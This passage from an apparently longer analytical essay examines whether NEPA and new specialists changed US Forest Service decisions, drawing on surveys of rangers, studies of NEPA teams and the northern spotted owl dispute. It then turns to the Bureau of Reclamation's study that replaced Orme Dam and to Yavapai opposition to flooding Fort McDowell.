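Before NEPA, the Service wrote separate plans for timber, wildlife and other resources, with little coordination between them. By 1990 it generally wrote a single plan for each forest. But Ackerman found that the Service had analysed proposals across disciplines much more easily than it had integrated its decisions. The invented sale shows why. A ranger could read six accurate reports on hawks, trout, soil and timber and still not know how much timber to give up to protect a nest.

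Ackerman adds that officials often took refuge in a middle position, which changed existing practice only a little and let them treat the comments from each side as cancelling out. Specialists may have influenced where the middle lay, but usually a forester still weighed the reports against one another, and that forester's superiors also had views.

Those superiors became more important during the 1970s and 1980s. The Service had traditionally left decisions to its lowest levels, but as lawsuits and legal requirements multiplied, it gave higher officials more authority and standardized its procedures, because local variation made its decisions easier to challenge. This complicates Taylor's argument. Fear of litigation gives a ranger reason to listen to the district's biologist, but it also gives the regional office reason to take the decision away from the ranger. The biologist's advice then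 has to pass through several layers of managers who have never seen the site. Ackerman says that during the preparation of guidelines for the northern spotted owl, managers sometimes asked biologists to change how they characterized their data.

The clearest case of managers overriding staff concerned roadless areas, large tracts that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. Courts had repeatedly ruled that the Service had to assess the effect on an area's wilderness character before selling timber there. Ackerman reports that the Service often went ahead without such an assessment, despite dissent among its employees. Managers chose areas they thought uncontroversial and hoped nobody would appeal. When somebody did, managers withdrew the sale to avoid almost certain defeat in court.

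The roadless sales come close to testing how much outside litigants matter. Employees objected to the sales, which all had the same legal defect, but the Service withdrew the ones outsiders noticed and went ahead with the rest. Internal dissent did not stop a sale on its own, even though the dissenters were right about the law. Ackerman describes the practice in a single footnote and does not count the sales, but he had no obvious reason to invent something that reflected badly on his former employer. By his account, the Service's managers had learned which sales were risky but had not accepted the reason for the assessment.

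It is hard to say how much of this NEPA caused. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 required a plan for every national forest, and the planning process had to incorporate NEPA's procedures. The same specialists therefore wrote the same documents to satisfy both laws, and Ackerman thought it difficult to tell the laws' effects apart. Regulations under the 1976 act also required the Service to maintain viable populations of vertebrate species. Biologists could therefore argue that a plan broke a rule, whereas NEPA let them argue only that an assessment had left something out.

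Events before 1976 are easier to attribute. The Service's first national review of roadless areas was meant to settle which ones it would recommend as wilderness. It ended when a federal court in 1973 blocked development based on the review until the Service wrote an impact statement. Outsiders could therefore stop the agency with NEPA alone. A second review also failed in court because of NEPA, in 1982, and Congress eventually decided the matter state by state. The lawsuits forced the Service to redo its analysis and moved the decision outside the agency.

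### What rangers and supervisors believed

If the new specialists changed the Service, their influence should have reached the line officers. Twight and his colleagues drew on 1981 survey responses from 400 district rangers and 57 forest supervisors, and concluded that the rangers' attitudes were close to those of timber and grazing users and far from those of environmentalists. They attributed this to the methods Kaufman had described, under which the Service hired mainly from one profession and promoted people who had absorbed its outlook, and they saw little prospect of internal dissent.

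Brown and Harris put thirteen of the same questions to line officers in the summer of 1990. They received usable answers from 246 rangers, 72 per cent of those they approached, and from 70 supervisors, or 56 per cent. Seven of the questions asked about the uses of the national forests, on a scale from 1 (favourable) to 5 (unfavourable). The average answers to five of them were:

| Proposal | Rangers, 1981 | Rangers, 1990 | Supervisors, 1981 | Supervisors, 1990 |
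|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce more wood | 2.35 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 3.99 |
| Use herbicides on brush | 1.96 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 3.40 |
| Develop forage for livestock | 2.23 | 3.06 | 2.11 | 3.01 |
| Develop energy and other minerals | 2.08 | 2.84 | 1.96 | 2.74 |
| Develop land for recreation | 2.13 | 1.77 | 1.81 | 1.60 |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the change in supervisors' view of recreation. Line officers went from favouring more timber production to opposing it within nine years.

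Brown and Harris also asked six questions from a national opinion poll, using a seven-point scale on which 4 was neutral. In 1981 rangers leaned towards economic growth over environmental protection (4.70), but in 1990 they leaned clearly towards protection (2.57). On whether the country should preserve nature for its own sake or use it to produce goods, they moved from strong support for use (5.61) to roughly neutral (4.14). Rangers in 1990 were much more worried about the environment than those in 1981, but they still saw forests partly as a source of goods.

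The surveys reached people who held the same jobs in different years, so they don't show whether individuals changed their minds. The average ranger had worked for the Service for 18.6 years in 1981 and 20.5 years in 1990, so the typical ranger in the first survey had joined in the early 1960s and the typical ranger in the second around 1970, as NEPA took effect. The second group had spent nearly their whole careers writing or reading impact assessments beside specialists from other fields, which would fit Taylor's argument. But they had also been students or new recruits when the environmental movement was growing, and may have joined the Service with different views.

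Most of these officers were still foresters, so biologists cannot have produced the shift simply by taking over line positions. Brown and Harris did not measure how many specialists each ranger worked with, and they point to other influences during the 1980s, including public attention to endangered species and criticism of timber sales that lost money. Comparing the officers' answers with those of rangers who worked without specialists, or with the public's answers in the same years, would help show whether the teams mattered.

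Changed attitudes had not yet reduced logging. Timber harvests from the national forests in the 1980s were at or near record levels, even as line officers were turning against increased production. Brown and Harris describe a dispute in the Service's northern Rockies region, where the harvest targets set by Congress were well above what the Service's professionals thought the forests could sustain. The political scientist Paul Culhane doubted whether Service managers had any freedom left to make policy based on their personal values. Brown and Harris disagreed, citing their finding that 65 per cent of line officers rejected the statement that the agency could do little to change the most important policies, though this shows only that line officers felt they had influence.

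Other surveys also found change. Mohai summarizes a 1994 report in which the vast majority of line and staff employees thought the Service had become more sensitive to environmental concerns and more responsive to the public. They approved of this direction and thought the Service had considerably further to go. Because employees are not neutral judges of their employer, it is useful that Jones and Mohai asked outsiders in 1995. Environmentalists, timber industry representatives and the heads of forestry schools largely agreed about how much the Service had changed and why, though they disagreed about whether the change was for the better. Industry representatives who disliked the change had no reason to exaggerate it to make the Service look good.

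Both groups gave their opinions after lawsuits over the northern spotted owl had forced changes in logging. Mohai also thought that two colleagues, Jones and Taylor, had made a strong case that lawsuits and appeals were important catalysts. Their study of two decades of litigation examined who sued, which cases succeeded and what effect they had. Even if the courts caused the change, the new specialists may have been essential, because somebody inside the Service had to produce the evidence plaintiffs relied on. Opinion surveys cannot separate the courts' contribution from the specialists'.

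### Whether the agency changed the specialists

Taylor's argument also requires specialists to keep their own views after years in the agency. In the early 1980s, Kennedy and J. A. Mincolla surveyed employees about the values that the Service rewarded most. According to Apple, employees named loyalty, productivity and getting along with people on interdisciplinary teams. NEPA had made this kind of teamwork much more important. Getting along probably helped specialists get a hearing, but those who become known for it may also learn to drop their objections.

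Kennedy and Mincolla found that it was harder for new biologists than for new foresters to reconcile loyalty to their profession with loyalty to the Forest Service. Biologists often challenged the agency's decisions and traditions, which others sometimes saw as disloyal. The agency had evidently not won them over in their first few years. But a study of recent recruits cannot show what happened later, and some who objected most may have left.

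The agency's rewards had changed little by the end of the decade. Brown and Harris cite a survey for a 1989 meeting of forest supervisors and the chief, in which respondents thought the Service should most reward competence, care for healthy ecosystems and concern for future generations. They said it rewarded these among the least, and that the surest ways to get ahead were loyalty, meeting targets and promoting the agency's image. In the same year, dissatisfied employees founded the Association of Forest Service Employees for Environmental Ethics to press for reform from within. The group's existence suggests that the agency had not fully absorbed its new specialists, but also that they had too little influence within their teams. Some employees who raised objections suffered for it.

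A much larger survey gives a better idea of how specialists and line officers differed once both were used to NEPA. In 2006 nearly 8,000 Service employees worked on almost 6,000 NEPA processes, at a cost of $365 million. For *The meaning of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2010), Stern, Predmore and colleagues invited 6,277 people involved in such work to complete an online questionnaire in May 2008, and 3,321 did. They compared 1,948 "implementers", who mainly served on or led interdisciplinary teams, with 355 line officers, 153 advisers and 392 people who both advised and served on teams.

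Each respondent could choose up to three measures of a successful NEPA process. Thirty-eight per cent of implementers and 24 per cent of line officers chose a decision that minimized environmental harm, while 31 per cent of implementers and 40 per cent of line officers chose getting the project carried out. When asked about the purposes of the process, 16 per cent of implementers and 7 per cent of line officers chose making the agency's actions more sensitive to the environment.

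These gaps suggest that the Service had not entirely co-opted its specialists almost forty years after the Act. But the gaps are modest, and they are smaller still on the seven-point ratings, where implementers gave minimizing environmental harm an average of 5.75 and line officers gave it 5.46. Stern and colleagues also grouped people by role rather than training, so the implementers included foresters and engineers as well as biologists. The survey cannot rule out that the differences may come from people's current jobs, in which case a biologist promoted to ranger might soon answer as other rangers do.

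Stern and colleagues emphasize the pressures of each job. Line officers felt answerable to their superiors for measurable results, because budgets depended on those results. Specialists had to satisfy local residents, scientific colleagues and the ranger, and some saw themselves as defenders of a particular resource. One specialist wrote that pressure to reach a certain conclusion about effects was "very dangerous to the integrity of the process". Another employee, with thirty years in the Service, said they had met only a handful of line officers who really used the process to improve their decisions.

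Those are two of 838 comments, and the figures are less clear-cut. Line officers were somewhat more likely than implementers (33 per cent to 26) to name improving the final decision as one of NEPA's main purposes. Rangers may sincerely believe that the process should improve decisions and still have little time for it when a target is due. The targets need not favour logging, since they could include miles of stream restored as well as timber sold. If targets do limit rangers' time in this way, Congress and headquarters could change what rangers do by changing the targets, whatever the specialists advise.

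Implementers also rated protection from litigation higher as a purpose of the process than line officers did, at 4.01 out of 7 compared with 3.22. Taylor's argument would lead us to expect the opposite, since managers are supposed to be the ones who fear lawsuits. But the questionnaire asked what the process ought to achieve, and a ranger can dread a lawsuit without thinking that the purpose of an assessment is to avoid one. Specialists may also take the threat more personally because a lawsuit attacks the chapters they wrote.

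### Ten teams

NEPA calls for an interdisciplinary approach, but specialists can divide up the work and hardly speak to one another. In *Interdisciplinary collaboration within project-level NEPA teams in the US Forest Service*, Freeman, Stern and colleagues studied ten teams that had completed assessments under a 2005 rule on where people could drive motor vehicles in the national forests. They chose the ten from a pool of 27 to get a range of opinions about the outcome and about how much members had disagreed. The teams had 7 to 27 members, and 50 of the 127 people the researchers approached gave interviews.

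On four teams, members worked together for most of the project. They met often, helped to define the task and commented on matters outside their own fields. Two teams collaborated only occasionally, sometimes because a deadline was close. On the other four, specialists mostly wrote their own sections and rarely dealt with other disciplines. None of the ten worked together as a whole team on the final document. The invented timber sale, with its argument over the biologist's sentence, therefore involves more collaboration than many real ones.

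All four collaborative teams faced strong public interest. Their members expected trouble and thought that involving the public early would save time later. The two teams that collaborated occasionally drew little outside interest. This fits Taylor's view that outsiders strengthen the position of specialists. But members of the collaborative teams mostly worked in the same office or within 20 miles of each other, while members of the other two teams were often an hour or more apart. With so few teams, it is impossible to tell whether public interest or proximity made the difference.

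The teams that mostly worked apart had other problems. One hired an out-of-state contractor whose work was so poor that staff had to rush to redo much of it. Another used a contractor successfully, but its members never felt fully involved. On a third, the forest's leaders took little interest until the team leader asked for help. The forest supervisor then ordered the rangers to engage with the project and finish it that year, and the team members worked separately to meet the deadline. Relations on the fourth were hostile before the project began. One member said someone had vandalized his property after a disagreement with co-workers, and he believed the cause was his refusal to sign off on an analysis he thought was flawed.

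The two contracts illustrate Skillen's worry about outsourcing. Even if a consultant describes the effects on elk well, the consultant then leaves, and the ranger has no new colleague to ask about the next project. The third team shows how much depended on the line officers, since the specialists could not make their own project a priority and the team leader had no formal authority even over the other members.

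Leaders still mattered. Some encouraged members to set goals and propose ideas, while others assigned tasks and controlled communication. One leader had the specialists design an alternative in which each asked for everything his or her own resource needed, which brought out issues that others had not noticed. On collaborative teams whose leaders encouraged participation, everyone interviewed was satisfied with the outcome. Results were more mixed under directive leaders. Satisfaction is a weak measure of success, though, since a satisfied team can still make a bad recommendation. The researchers offer their conclusions as hypotheses, and a team planning a controversial timber sale may not behave like one deciding where people may ride motorcycles.

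The Service wanted answers about teams partly for its own purposes. *NEPA for the 21st century* (Huber-Stearns and Acton) reports that it launched an initiative in 2006 to find better ways of carrying out its duties under the Act. Its research station also supplied two co-authors of the study of ten teams and paid for Martin's thesis. Despite this involvement, the findings are hardly flattering. A companion article, *From the office to the field* (Stern, Predmore and colleagues, 2010), found general agreement that an effective team was important but none on what made one effective.

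Martin's interviews suggest that team members spent most of their time and energy guarding against delay, public opposition, appeals and lawsuits, and less on threats to the forest itself. Martin also reports that Stern and Predmore (2012), in *The importance of team functioning*, found collaboration within a team to be one of the best predictors of outcomes that mattered to the Service, including avoiding litigation, keeping up morale, finishing efficiently and achieving the project's purpose.

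Outside pressure thus put biologists on the team but also took up much of their time. A biologist who spends a week making the wildlife chapter difficult to attack in court may help the hawks, because a ranger will find it harder to ignore a well-documented harm. But that week might have been better spent walking the slope with the silviculturist before anyone drew the sale boundaries.

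## The northern spotted owl and the Forest Service's biologists

The northern spotted owl lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest, which in the 1980s held some of the Forest Service's most valuable timber. The Service could not do its usual logging on land it set aside for owls, so its biologists' advice could shrink the timber programme across two states. Ackerman mentions millions of acres and thousands of jobs.

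Biologists inside the Service may well have been worried about the owl already, but an appeal made it a formal problem for their managers. In June 1984 the Service approved a Regional Guide, which set standards for the national forests of Oregon and Washington. Opponents appealed to the Department of Agriculture, the Service's parent department, over how the guide treated the owl. In March 1985 a Deputy Assistant Secretary sent the guide back and ordered a supplement to its impact statement, with a new analysis that took account of recent biological information.

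### What counted as enough owls

The biologists' main task was to say how the Service should manage habitat to keep the owl population viable, meaning able to sustain itself. This task came from the regulations under the National Forest Management Act of 1976. Dennis Roth and Frank Harmon, historians who worked for the Service, trace the history of those regulations in a monograph collected in *Policy background documents, Vol. IV*. The Act required planners to provide for a diversity of plants and animals within the forests' overall multiple-use objectives, which left managers wide discretion. The regulations, which seven outside professors reviewed in draft, were stricter. They required each national forest to maintain well-distributed populations of its vertebrate species and to monitor certain species as indicators of the effects of logging.

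The biologists had little earlier research or expertise to draw on. Terry West, another Forest Service historian, cites a finding that nobody had made a comprehensive ecological study of the Pacific forest until Jerry Franklin did in 1981. West also interviewed a retired ranger from south-west Oregon whose district had no wildlife specialist when he took over in 1958. The foresters did the wildlife work themselves, and the ranger had taken three credit hours of wildlife courses at college.

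For the supplement, the Service drew on data it had gathered for the original guide, for each forest's plan and for the supplement. Staff had collected the data at different times and places to answer different questions, so the figures were often inconsistent. Even complete data would not have settled whether the owl population was viable, because scientists had no agreed way to define a viable population. The supplement was also one of the first impact statements under a new rule from the Council on Environmental Quality. The old rule had required agencies to analyse the worst case when they lacked information, and for a declining species the worst case could be extinction.

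This uncertainty made managers depend on the biologists, since nobody else could say what the viability rule meant for owls. It also made the biologists easier to press, because no single answer was plainly correct. Ackerman reports that managers asked biologists to recast their data for this supplement to change emphases and perceptions, and that the requests extended to the biologists' conclusions. He does not accuse anyone of inventing figures.

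### What the managers were deciding

Managers wanted to know whether the Service could keep the owl viable while giving up an "acceptable" amount of timber and other resources. According to Ackerman, many people had a say in the answer, including the regional forester, the chief, officials in two departments and some members of Congress. The further they were from the field, the more they cared about appearances and about finding a position between the timber industry and environmentalists.

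John Crowell, the Assistant Secretary responsible for the Service from 1981 to 1984, had urged it to sell more timber. Roth and Harmon report that he once overruled the regional forester in Portland and told him to begin sales in roadless areas. Assistant secretaries before the late 1970s had generally monitored the Service without dictating its decisions. Ackerman reports that officials delayed forest plans in the heavily logged regions while they adjusted the planning procedures, largely because the procedures had produced timber levels they considered too low. But the official who sent back the owl guidelines in 1985 worked for the same department, so its appointees did not always obstruct the biologists.

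Timber targets were hard to change even when local staff thought them wrong. The retired ranger told West that his area's allowable cut was 24 million board feet a year in both 1958 and 1981. He thought the Service should have lowered the figure to reflect places it could not log, but called this a political problem. Many of his generation did not welcome specialists who might have argued for lower figures. According to the Forest History Society's *New Faces, Changing Values*, studies in the 1980s found that many older timber managers regarded wildlife management as an unwelcome constraint on logging and said so openly.

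Ackerman gives several reasons why managers took the owl seriously anyway, the most important being fear of the Endangered Species Act. If the US Fish and Wildlife Service, part of a different department, listed the owl as threatened or endangered, it would gain authority over the owl's critical habitat and the standards for managing it. The Forest Service did not want another agency to control its land, and it expected severe consequences for its other work. This fear gave managers a selfish reason to do something for the owl years before any listing.

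Managers had other reasons to be cautious about doing too much. The owl's habitat needs would set a precedent for the Bureau of Land Management's forests and for private land. Managers had also spent heavily on the owl and worried that people would expect similar studies of other species. This was nearly the opposite of agency learning, because an agency that had learned from the owl would have looked earlier at the next species in trouble.

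The Service also chose to assess guidelines for the owl alone rather than its management of old-growth forest in general. Ackerman thinks this made the decision easier to defend but left the underlying dispute unresolved. Environmentalists wanted to save the old forest and reduce the area open to logging, while the timber industry wanted to keep jobs and access to the land. The impact statement therefore presented the decision as a biological one, although the people making it weighed jobs, precedent and the mood of Congress.

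### Why delay did not help the owl

In the Gillham Dam case, opponents gained a year because a court stopped work while the Army Corps of Engineers improved its environmental impact statement. Ackerman explains that delay affects a continuing programme differently. Postponing a decision on a new dam leaves the river as it is, but an agency that postpones a decision on how to manage a forest goes on managing it under the old rules, even if everyone agrees they are out of date.

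The supplement took about three and a half years. During that time the Service knew its 1984 standards for the owl were inadequate, but they were the only ones it had adopted through a NEPA assessment. Its stated policy was to preserve the options that the biologists were studying. Ackerman says the Service applied this policy unevenly and that the options undoubtedly narrowed. If an internal advocate asked for more time to study the owl, habitat could therefore be lost while the study continued.

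This weakens part of Taylor's argument as it applies to programmes. Managers fear a slow assessment when it holds up something they want to build. They have less to fear from one that lets existing timber sales continue, unless a court stops those sales while the agency completes the assessment.

### Forty-two thousand responses

The owl impact statement drew 42,000 responses, a large majority of them form letters. Ackerman mentions the figure in the Service's defence, because he does not see how any agency could make good use of so many. NEPA's procedures require an agency to answer substantive comments, but one answer can deal with thousands of copies of the same letter. Biologists could learn from the letters that people cared about owls or jobs, but not how much forest a pair of owls needs.

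A large response also partly reflects who is better organized. The Service's second national review of roadless areas, in the late 1970s, drew more than 200,000 responses, from printed postcards to detailed letters. Roth and Harmon say the timber industry did a good job of getting its supporters to write. The Service recommended 15 million of the 62 million acres for wilderness and 36 million for other uses, and the industry was privately fairly pleased. California then sued, against the advice of national wilderness groups, and a court blocked development in 47 roadless areas, which affected those areas more than all the letters had.

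The owl letters probably had some influence, because managers considered the political consequences of their decision, including what Congress might think, and members of Congress notice when many constituents write. But this kind of influence does little for a staff biologist. The letters add political pressure from both sides of the argument about jobs and forests without making it harder for a manager to overrule a finding about owls.

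### The court, Congress and headquarters

The chief, Dale Robertson, signed the new owl guidelines on 9 December 1988. On 24 March 1989 a federal judge, William Dwyer, granted preliminary relief in the Seattle Audubon Society's suit against Robertson. Ackerman cites the order as an example of how quickly the guidelines proved inadequate, but he does not say whether the judge relied on NEPA or on another law.

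Later that year, Congress used a rider to a spending law to change the Service's guidelines, set temporary standards for protecting the owl and specify how much timber the Service should sell in fiscal years 1989 and 1990. The rider also limited and sped up court review of these measures. Congress had used riders before, including one that lifted a court's ban on logging in another part of Oregon. For those two years, the timber programme depended largely on Congress, and the biologists could not make the standards stricter or count on a court to do so.

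Despite the rider, the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the owl as threatened in 1990, an outcome the Forest Service had spent years trying to avoid. Ackerman thought the listing soon overshadowed the guidelines. Forest Service managers now had to deal with biologists at another agency, whom they could not ask to change their emphasis.

West's account suggests that it also took outside pressure to get the attention of the Service's own headquarters. In 1990, after three years at the Washington office, he wrote a sardonic and, he admitted, somewhat unscientific sketch of life there. He said headquarters began to deal with logging levels, old growth and the owl only after outside groups had pressed Congress to investigate. By then the dispute had been demoralizing the Service's staff in the Pacific Northwest for years. If he was right, the information available inside the agency all along had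 not been enough to make headquarters address these issues.

Biologists did gain some standing. In 1990 Robertson was promoting a programme called New Perspectives, meant to manage whole ecosystems and have scientists and managers work together. By the early 1990s, West writes, plans to protect the owl and other species had led the Service to endorse ecosystem management as a general policy. He thought political pressure over two decades had forced the change, and that the Service's emphasis on timber and other products had largely overwhelmed earlier efforts from within. Late in 1990 he still found biologists often at odds with line officers.

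Funding and jobs also shifted towards the biologists' fields, though not only because of the owl. A 1974 law called for a long-term programme to guide Congress's spending on the Service. According to Roth and Harmon, timber sales received an average of 97 per cent of the funding the 1975 programme recommended, while recreation, wildlife, range, and soil and water work received between 58 and 74 per cent. Wildlife and recreation budgets began to rise significantly in 1988 and 1989. Between 1983 and 1992, according to the Forest History Society, the Service cut jobs in engineering and range management, while employment in fields outside forestry generally grew. That growth began before the owl guidelines went to court, and the forest planning law accounts for some of it.

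The agency's leadership changed more slowly. Robertson had been a forest supervisor in Oregon, so he already knew the region's timber politics when he became chief in 1987. In 2001 the Service gave its second-highest post to Sally Collins, who had a degree in outdoor recreation and had worked as a wilderness specialist. Her appointment came more than a decade after the owl dispute began, too late to attribute to it with much confidence.

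### Which law supplied the leverage

NEPA alone would probably not have forced a change in logging. The Service could have predicted that the owl would disappear from some forests and still approved the timber sales. The Supreme Court similarly said in 1989 that the Service could lawfully sacrifice a mule deer herd. Ackerman doubted that many of the Service's final decisions differed much from those it would have made without NEPA. Without NEPA, forest planning under the 1976 act would still have required wildlife specialists, and the Endangered Species Act would still have allowed another agency to list the owl.

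The viability rule gave biologists a stronger argument than NEPA did, because a forecast that owls would decline could make a plan unlawful. The rule also mattered in FORPLAN, the computer model the Service used in forest planning to find the best combination of uses. Ackerman explains that FORPLAN could analyse only resources with a known value. Owls, unlike timber, have no price, so planners had to either add wildlife at the end, to make the answer look reasonable, or enter a fixed amount at the start. A binding standard gave biologists grounds to insist on the second method, so that the model had to find the best combination of uses with that amount already fixed.

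The Endangered Species Act constrained the Service more than the viability rule did, because Congress had enacted it and another department administered it. The viability rule was a regulation of the Department of Agriculture, which could rewrite it and in 1982 had already revised the regulations that contained it. The rule also depended on monitoring, which Ackerman says was among the first things the Service cut when money was short. But neither the act nor the rule could fully protect the biologists' position from Congress, as the 1989 rider showed.

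Ackerman himself concluded that Congress should make such decisions. He thought that dividing scarce forest between owls and loggers was a political choice that the Service had presented as a technical one. This is a fair objection to letting biologists decide how much timber the country should give up, but it is less persuasive against their role under the viability rule. The government had already made a political choice when it adopted the rule, and the biologists were working out what that choice required. If Congress or the department disliked the answer, either could change the rule openly, which seems better than asking biologists to soften their conclusions.

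Still, NEPA probably made the wildlife rules easier to enforce, because it helped outsiders check whether the Service was following them. The 1985 decision to send back the guide required a supplemental impact statement, which made the biologists' analysis public. Ackerman observes that challengers often used information the Service had released under NEPA and the 1976 act. But the two laws shared a planning process, so the 1976 act might have produced much of the same information by itself.

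Looking at other species in the same forests could separate the effects of the laws. The viability rule covered vertebrates but not snails or mosses. If the Service's biologists won changes for snails that nobody had proposed to list as endangered, the assessment duty must have mattered a good deal. If they won changes only for animals that the wildlife rules protected, most of their influence came from those rules.

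## The Orme Dam decision at the Bureau of Reclamation

Some younger employees at the Bureau of Reclamation, the Corps's main rival as a builder of dams, argued for a way of making decisions, whereas the Forest Service's biologists had argued for protecting an owl. They wanted the agency to lay out its options, judge them all by the same criteria and choose the best. The agency's older engineers already wanted to build Orme Dam, which would have flooded most of a Yavapai reservation near Phoenix, Arizona. In *The Struggle for Water*, the sociologist Wendy Espeland (1998) argues that the dispute changed the values of both groups and of the Yavapai.

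### A dam on Yavapai land

Reclamation proposed building the dam in 1947 where the Verde River joins the Salt. According to *Waters Resist* (Cooper, 2020), it would have been a mile long and 190 feet high. It later became part of the Central Arizona Project, which Congress authorized in 1968 to carry water from the Colorado River to Phoenix and Tucson. The dam was meant to store this water until farms and cities needed it, hold back floods, generate electricity and create a lake for recreation.

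Matsui (2011), in *Water-rights Settlements and Reclamation in Central Arizona as a Cross-cultural Experience*, says the lake would have covered 16,952 acres of the Fort McDowell reservation, or almost 85 per cent, while Cooper says nearly two-thirds. They probably used different figures for the reservation's size. Matsui divides by about 20,000 acres, but the old army post that became the reservation had about 25,000, which would give 68 per cent. About 279 of the 330 people who lived on the reservation in 1968 would have had to move. The government offered them the market price and 2,500 acres in a national forest. If they refused, it could take the land through the courts.

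The Yavapai had faced removal before. In 1875 the government forced nearly 1,400 of them to walk about 200 miles in winter to an Apache reservation, and many died. President Theodore Roosevelt set aside Fort McDowell for them in 1903, but within a few years federal officials planned to move them again, partly because the land was difficult to irrigate. The Yavapai resisted, and the government gave up the plan in the 1920s.

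The Fort McDowell community's opposition to the dam was on record by 1965, when the tribal chairman, Phillip Dorchester, wrote to Representative Morris Udall that it would destroy their homeland and flood their cemetery. Udall had learned from Reclamation's engineers that the wider project would work without the dam, and he was willing to drop it, but other supporters kept it in the bill. In 1969 a public meeting at Fort McDowell voted against the dam, but Bureau of Indian Affairs officials who had attended reported that the members supported it. Reclamation staff did not meet with the community about the dam until 1973.

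### The 1976 statement

Under NEPA, Reclamation filed an EIS for the whole project in 1972 and promised separate statements for the main parts. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Draft Environmental Statement* (1976) for the dam, published in May, named Orme Dam as the preferred choice, even though its summary acknowledged that the main impacts of construction would be the social and economic effects of moving the Yavapai. The summary listed these effects ahead of the loss of riverside habitat and archaeological sites. It also listed alternatives, including other sites, smaller schemes and no action.

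Its account of that harm was less candid than the summary suggests. Cooper quotes a passage in which the drafters took the community's survival of earlier threats as evidence of "vigorous survival elements in its culture". She reads this as an argument for the dam, since it implied that the community could survive this too. In the same month the Natelson Company, a Los Angeles consultancy, completed a study of Fort McDowell that Reclamation had commissioned. The consultants concluded that the dam would not destroy Yavapai culture and that better housing, construction jobs and a large cash payment would leave the tribe better off.

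The Yavapai voted against the dam by 144 to 57 in September 1976. Matsui reports that most of the 57 were presumably members who lived elsewhere, because unofficial votes among residents in 1973 and 1975 had produced only one in favour. Thomas Fredericks, a lawyer whom the tribal council hired in 1974, had recommended the referendum because he understood the tribal constitution to oblige the Bureau of Indian Affairs to support the result, so its officials could no longer report whatever they liked.

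### From 34 measures to eight plans

In 1977 President Carter recommended dropping the dam because of its cost and the harm it would do. According to the encyclopedia article *Orme Dam*, Arizona's members of Congress pressed him to reconsider, and his Interior Secretary, Cecil Andrus, asked Reclamation to identify a replacement. Floods then damaged property and cut roads around Phoenix in February and March 1978, which gave the dam's supporters a new argument. In July Reclamation began the Central Arizona Water Control Study to find ways to control floods and store the project's water.

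Stone and Ayres (1983), in *Historic Cultural Resources in Relation to the Central Arizona Water Control Study*, report that the planners started with 34 possible measures, such as building or altering a particular dam, raising levees or restricting building on the flood plain, and kept 20. The planners then compared measures that did the same job in different places, kept the best ten and combined them into 13 trial systems. From the same ten they assembled seven full plans, and added an eighth, in which Reclamation would do nothing, as a baseline. They soon dropped Plans 4 and 5 because of their cost and the social and environmental harm.

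The Bureau of Reclamation's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1983) explains how the planners measured harm. For each factor, such as recreation on streams, they forecast conditions in 2000 if Reclamation built nothing, and again if it carried out each plan. The difference between the two forecasts was the plan's "impact". They combined the impacts of a plan's dams to get the impact of the whole plan.

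They then judged how much each impact mattered, and called the result its "effect". They considered whether the change was good or bad, how long it would last, how large it was and the quality of what it affected. A small, brief change to something of low quality would usually count as insignificant. For some kinds of harm they gave two grades, one for the plan as it stood and one assuming measures to reduce the damage.

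The main social effect was relocation, which the planners assessed separately for the Yavapai, residents around Roosevelt Lake and a ranch family near Horseshoe Dam. They rated it most severe for the Yavapai. They also collected opinions through workshops, response forms, three public meetings in September 1981 and a "public values assessment" with organized groups, and treated public support as a separate criterion.

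In October 1981 the planning team held a "tradeoff" meeting to bring the results together. According to the Bureau of Reclamation, the team considered each plan's performance, cost, economic benefits, public acceptability, engineering feasibility, environmental impacts and social impacts, and how easily the agency could carry it out. The summary in the draft statement listed each plan's advantages and disadvantages side by side, without an overall score. Readers could see that one plan would supply more water and another would relocate fewer people, but they had to decide how much each point mattered.

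Plan 3 included a dam at the confluence, essentially Orme Dam under another name. Plan 6 replaced it with New Waddell Dam, on the Agua Fria River north-west of Phoenix, and Plan 2 did little beyond making existing dams safe. The planners' findings for these three plans were:

| | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra project water (acre-feet a year) | 16,000 | 163,000 | 137,600 |
| Flow in a 200-year flood (cubic feet per second) | 157,000 | 70,000–92,000 | 92,000 |
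| Flow in a 100-year flood (cubic feet per second) | 150,000 | 50,000–55,000 | 55,000 |
| Cost compared with other construction plans | Lowest | Highest | High |
| Impact on Fort McDowell | None | Severe | None |
| Public support | Minimal | Divided | Strong and broad |

An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep. A 200-year flood has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year. The flows are those the planners expected at the Phoenix airport.

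Plan 6 supplied 84 per cent as much extra water as Plan 3, for less money and with similar protection from floods. The Bureau of Reclamation also expected Plan 6 to have the highest annual economic benefits of any plan, mainly because New Waddell would help the agency manage its electricity. People around Roosevelt Lake and the ranch family would still have to move, although nobody lived in the area that New Waddell would affect. The work would also destroy riverside habitat and some archaeological sites.

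Reclamation's Arizona office recommended Plans 1, 3 and 6 as suitable, which left the dam at the confluence in contention after more than three years of study. In November James Watt, who had become Interior Secretary that year, chose Plan 6, citing its high performance, its public support and the fact that it spared Fort McDowell.

### What the Yavapai stood to lose

Espeland calls the younger employees the New Guard and describes them, in a chapter title, as "Agents of Rationality, Arbiters of Democracy". Her chapter on the older engineers is titled "Stand by Your Dam". The New Guard were committed to "rational choice", the idea that a decision-maker should compare the consequences of every option and pick the one that does best overall. Espeland treats rationality as something that people in an organization construct, and asks whose idea of it prevails.

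Many Yavapai rejected the comparison itself, and a higher figure for their losses would not have satisfied them. Cooper, drawing on Espeland's interviews, argues that Reclamation's offer falsely assumed that any piece of land could replace any other and that money would overcome any remaining reluctance. Hiawatha Hood, a Yavapai elder, said, "You could fill this whole room with money and I'd still want land." Another member of the community told Espeland that the dispute was about "still being here". In 1980 the tribal chairman, Clinton Pattea, said that the land was not a commodity and that the decision to sell it was not theirs to make.

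The study's methods had trouble recording a loss of this kind. The planners measured each impact against a forecast for the year 2000, so their comparison started from the present. The Yavapai saw the dam as another in a series of removals that had begun in the 1870s, and much of the harm they feared came from that history. Even an accurate forecast of housing and incomes could leave out that harm.

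The scale also did not distinguish among the worst effects. The Bureau of Reclamation rated Plan 3's effects on the Yavapai, endangered species, riverside habitat, archaeological sites and stream recreation all as "severe." Each rating may have been fair, but using the same word for all of them implied that the loss of a homeland was comparable in size to the loss of a place to go tubing. Elsewhere the planners described the Yavapai community of about 400 people as "highly cohesive" and said that it kept its traditional culture and religion. The next sentence covered the reservation's sand and gravel and its 680 acres of prime farmland.

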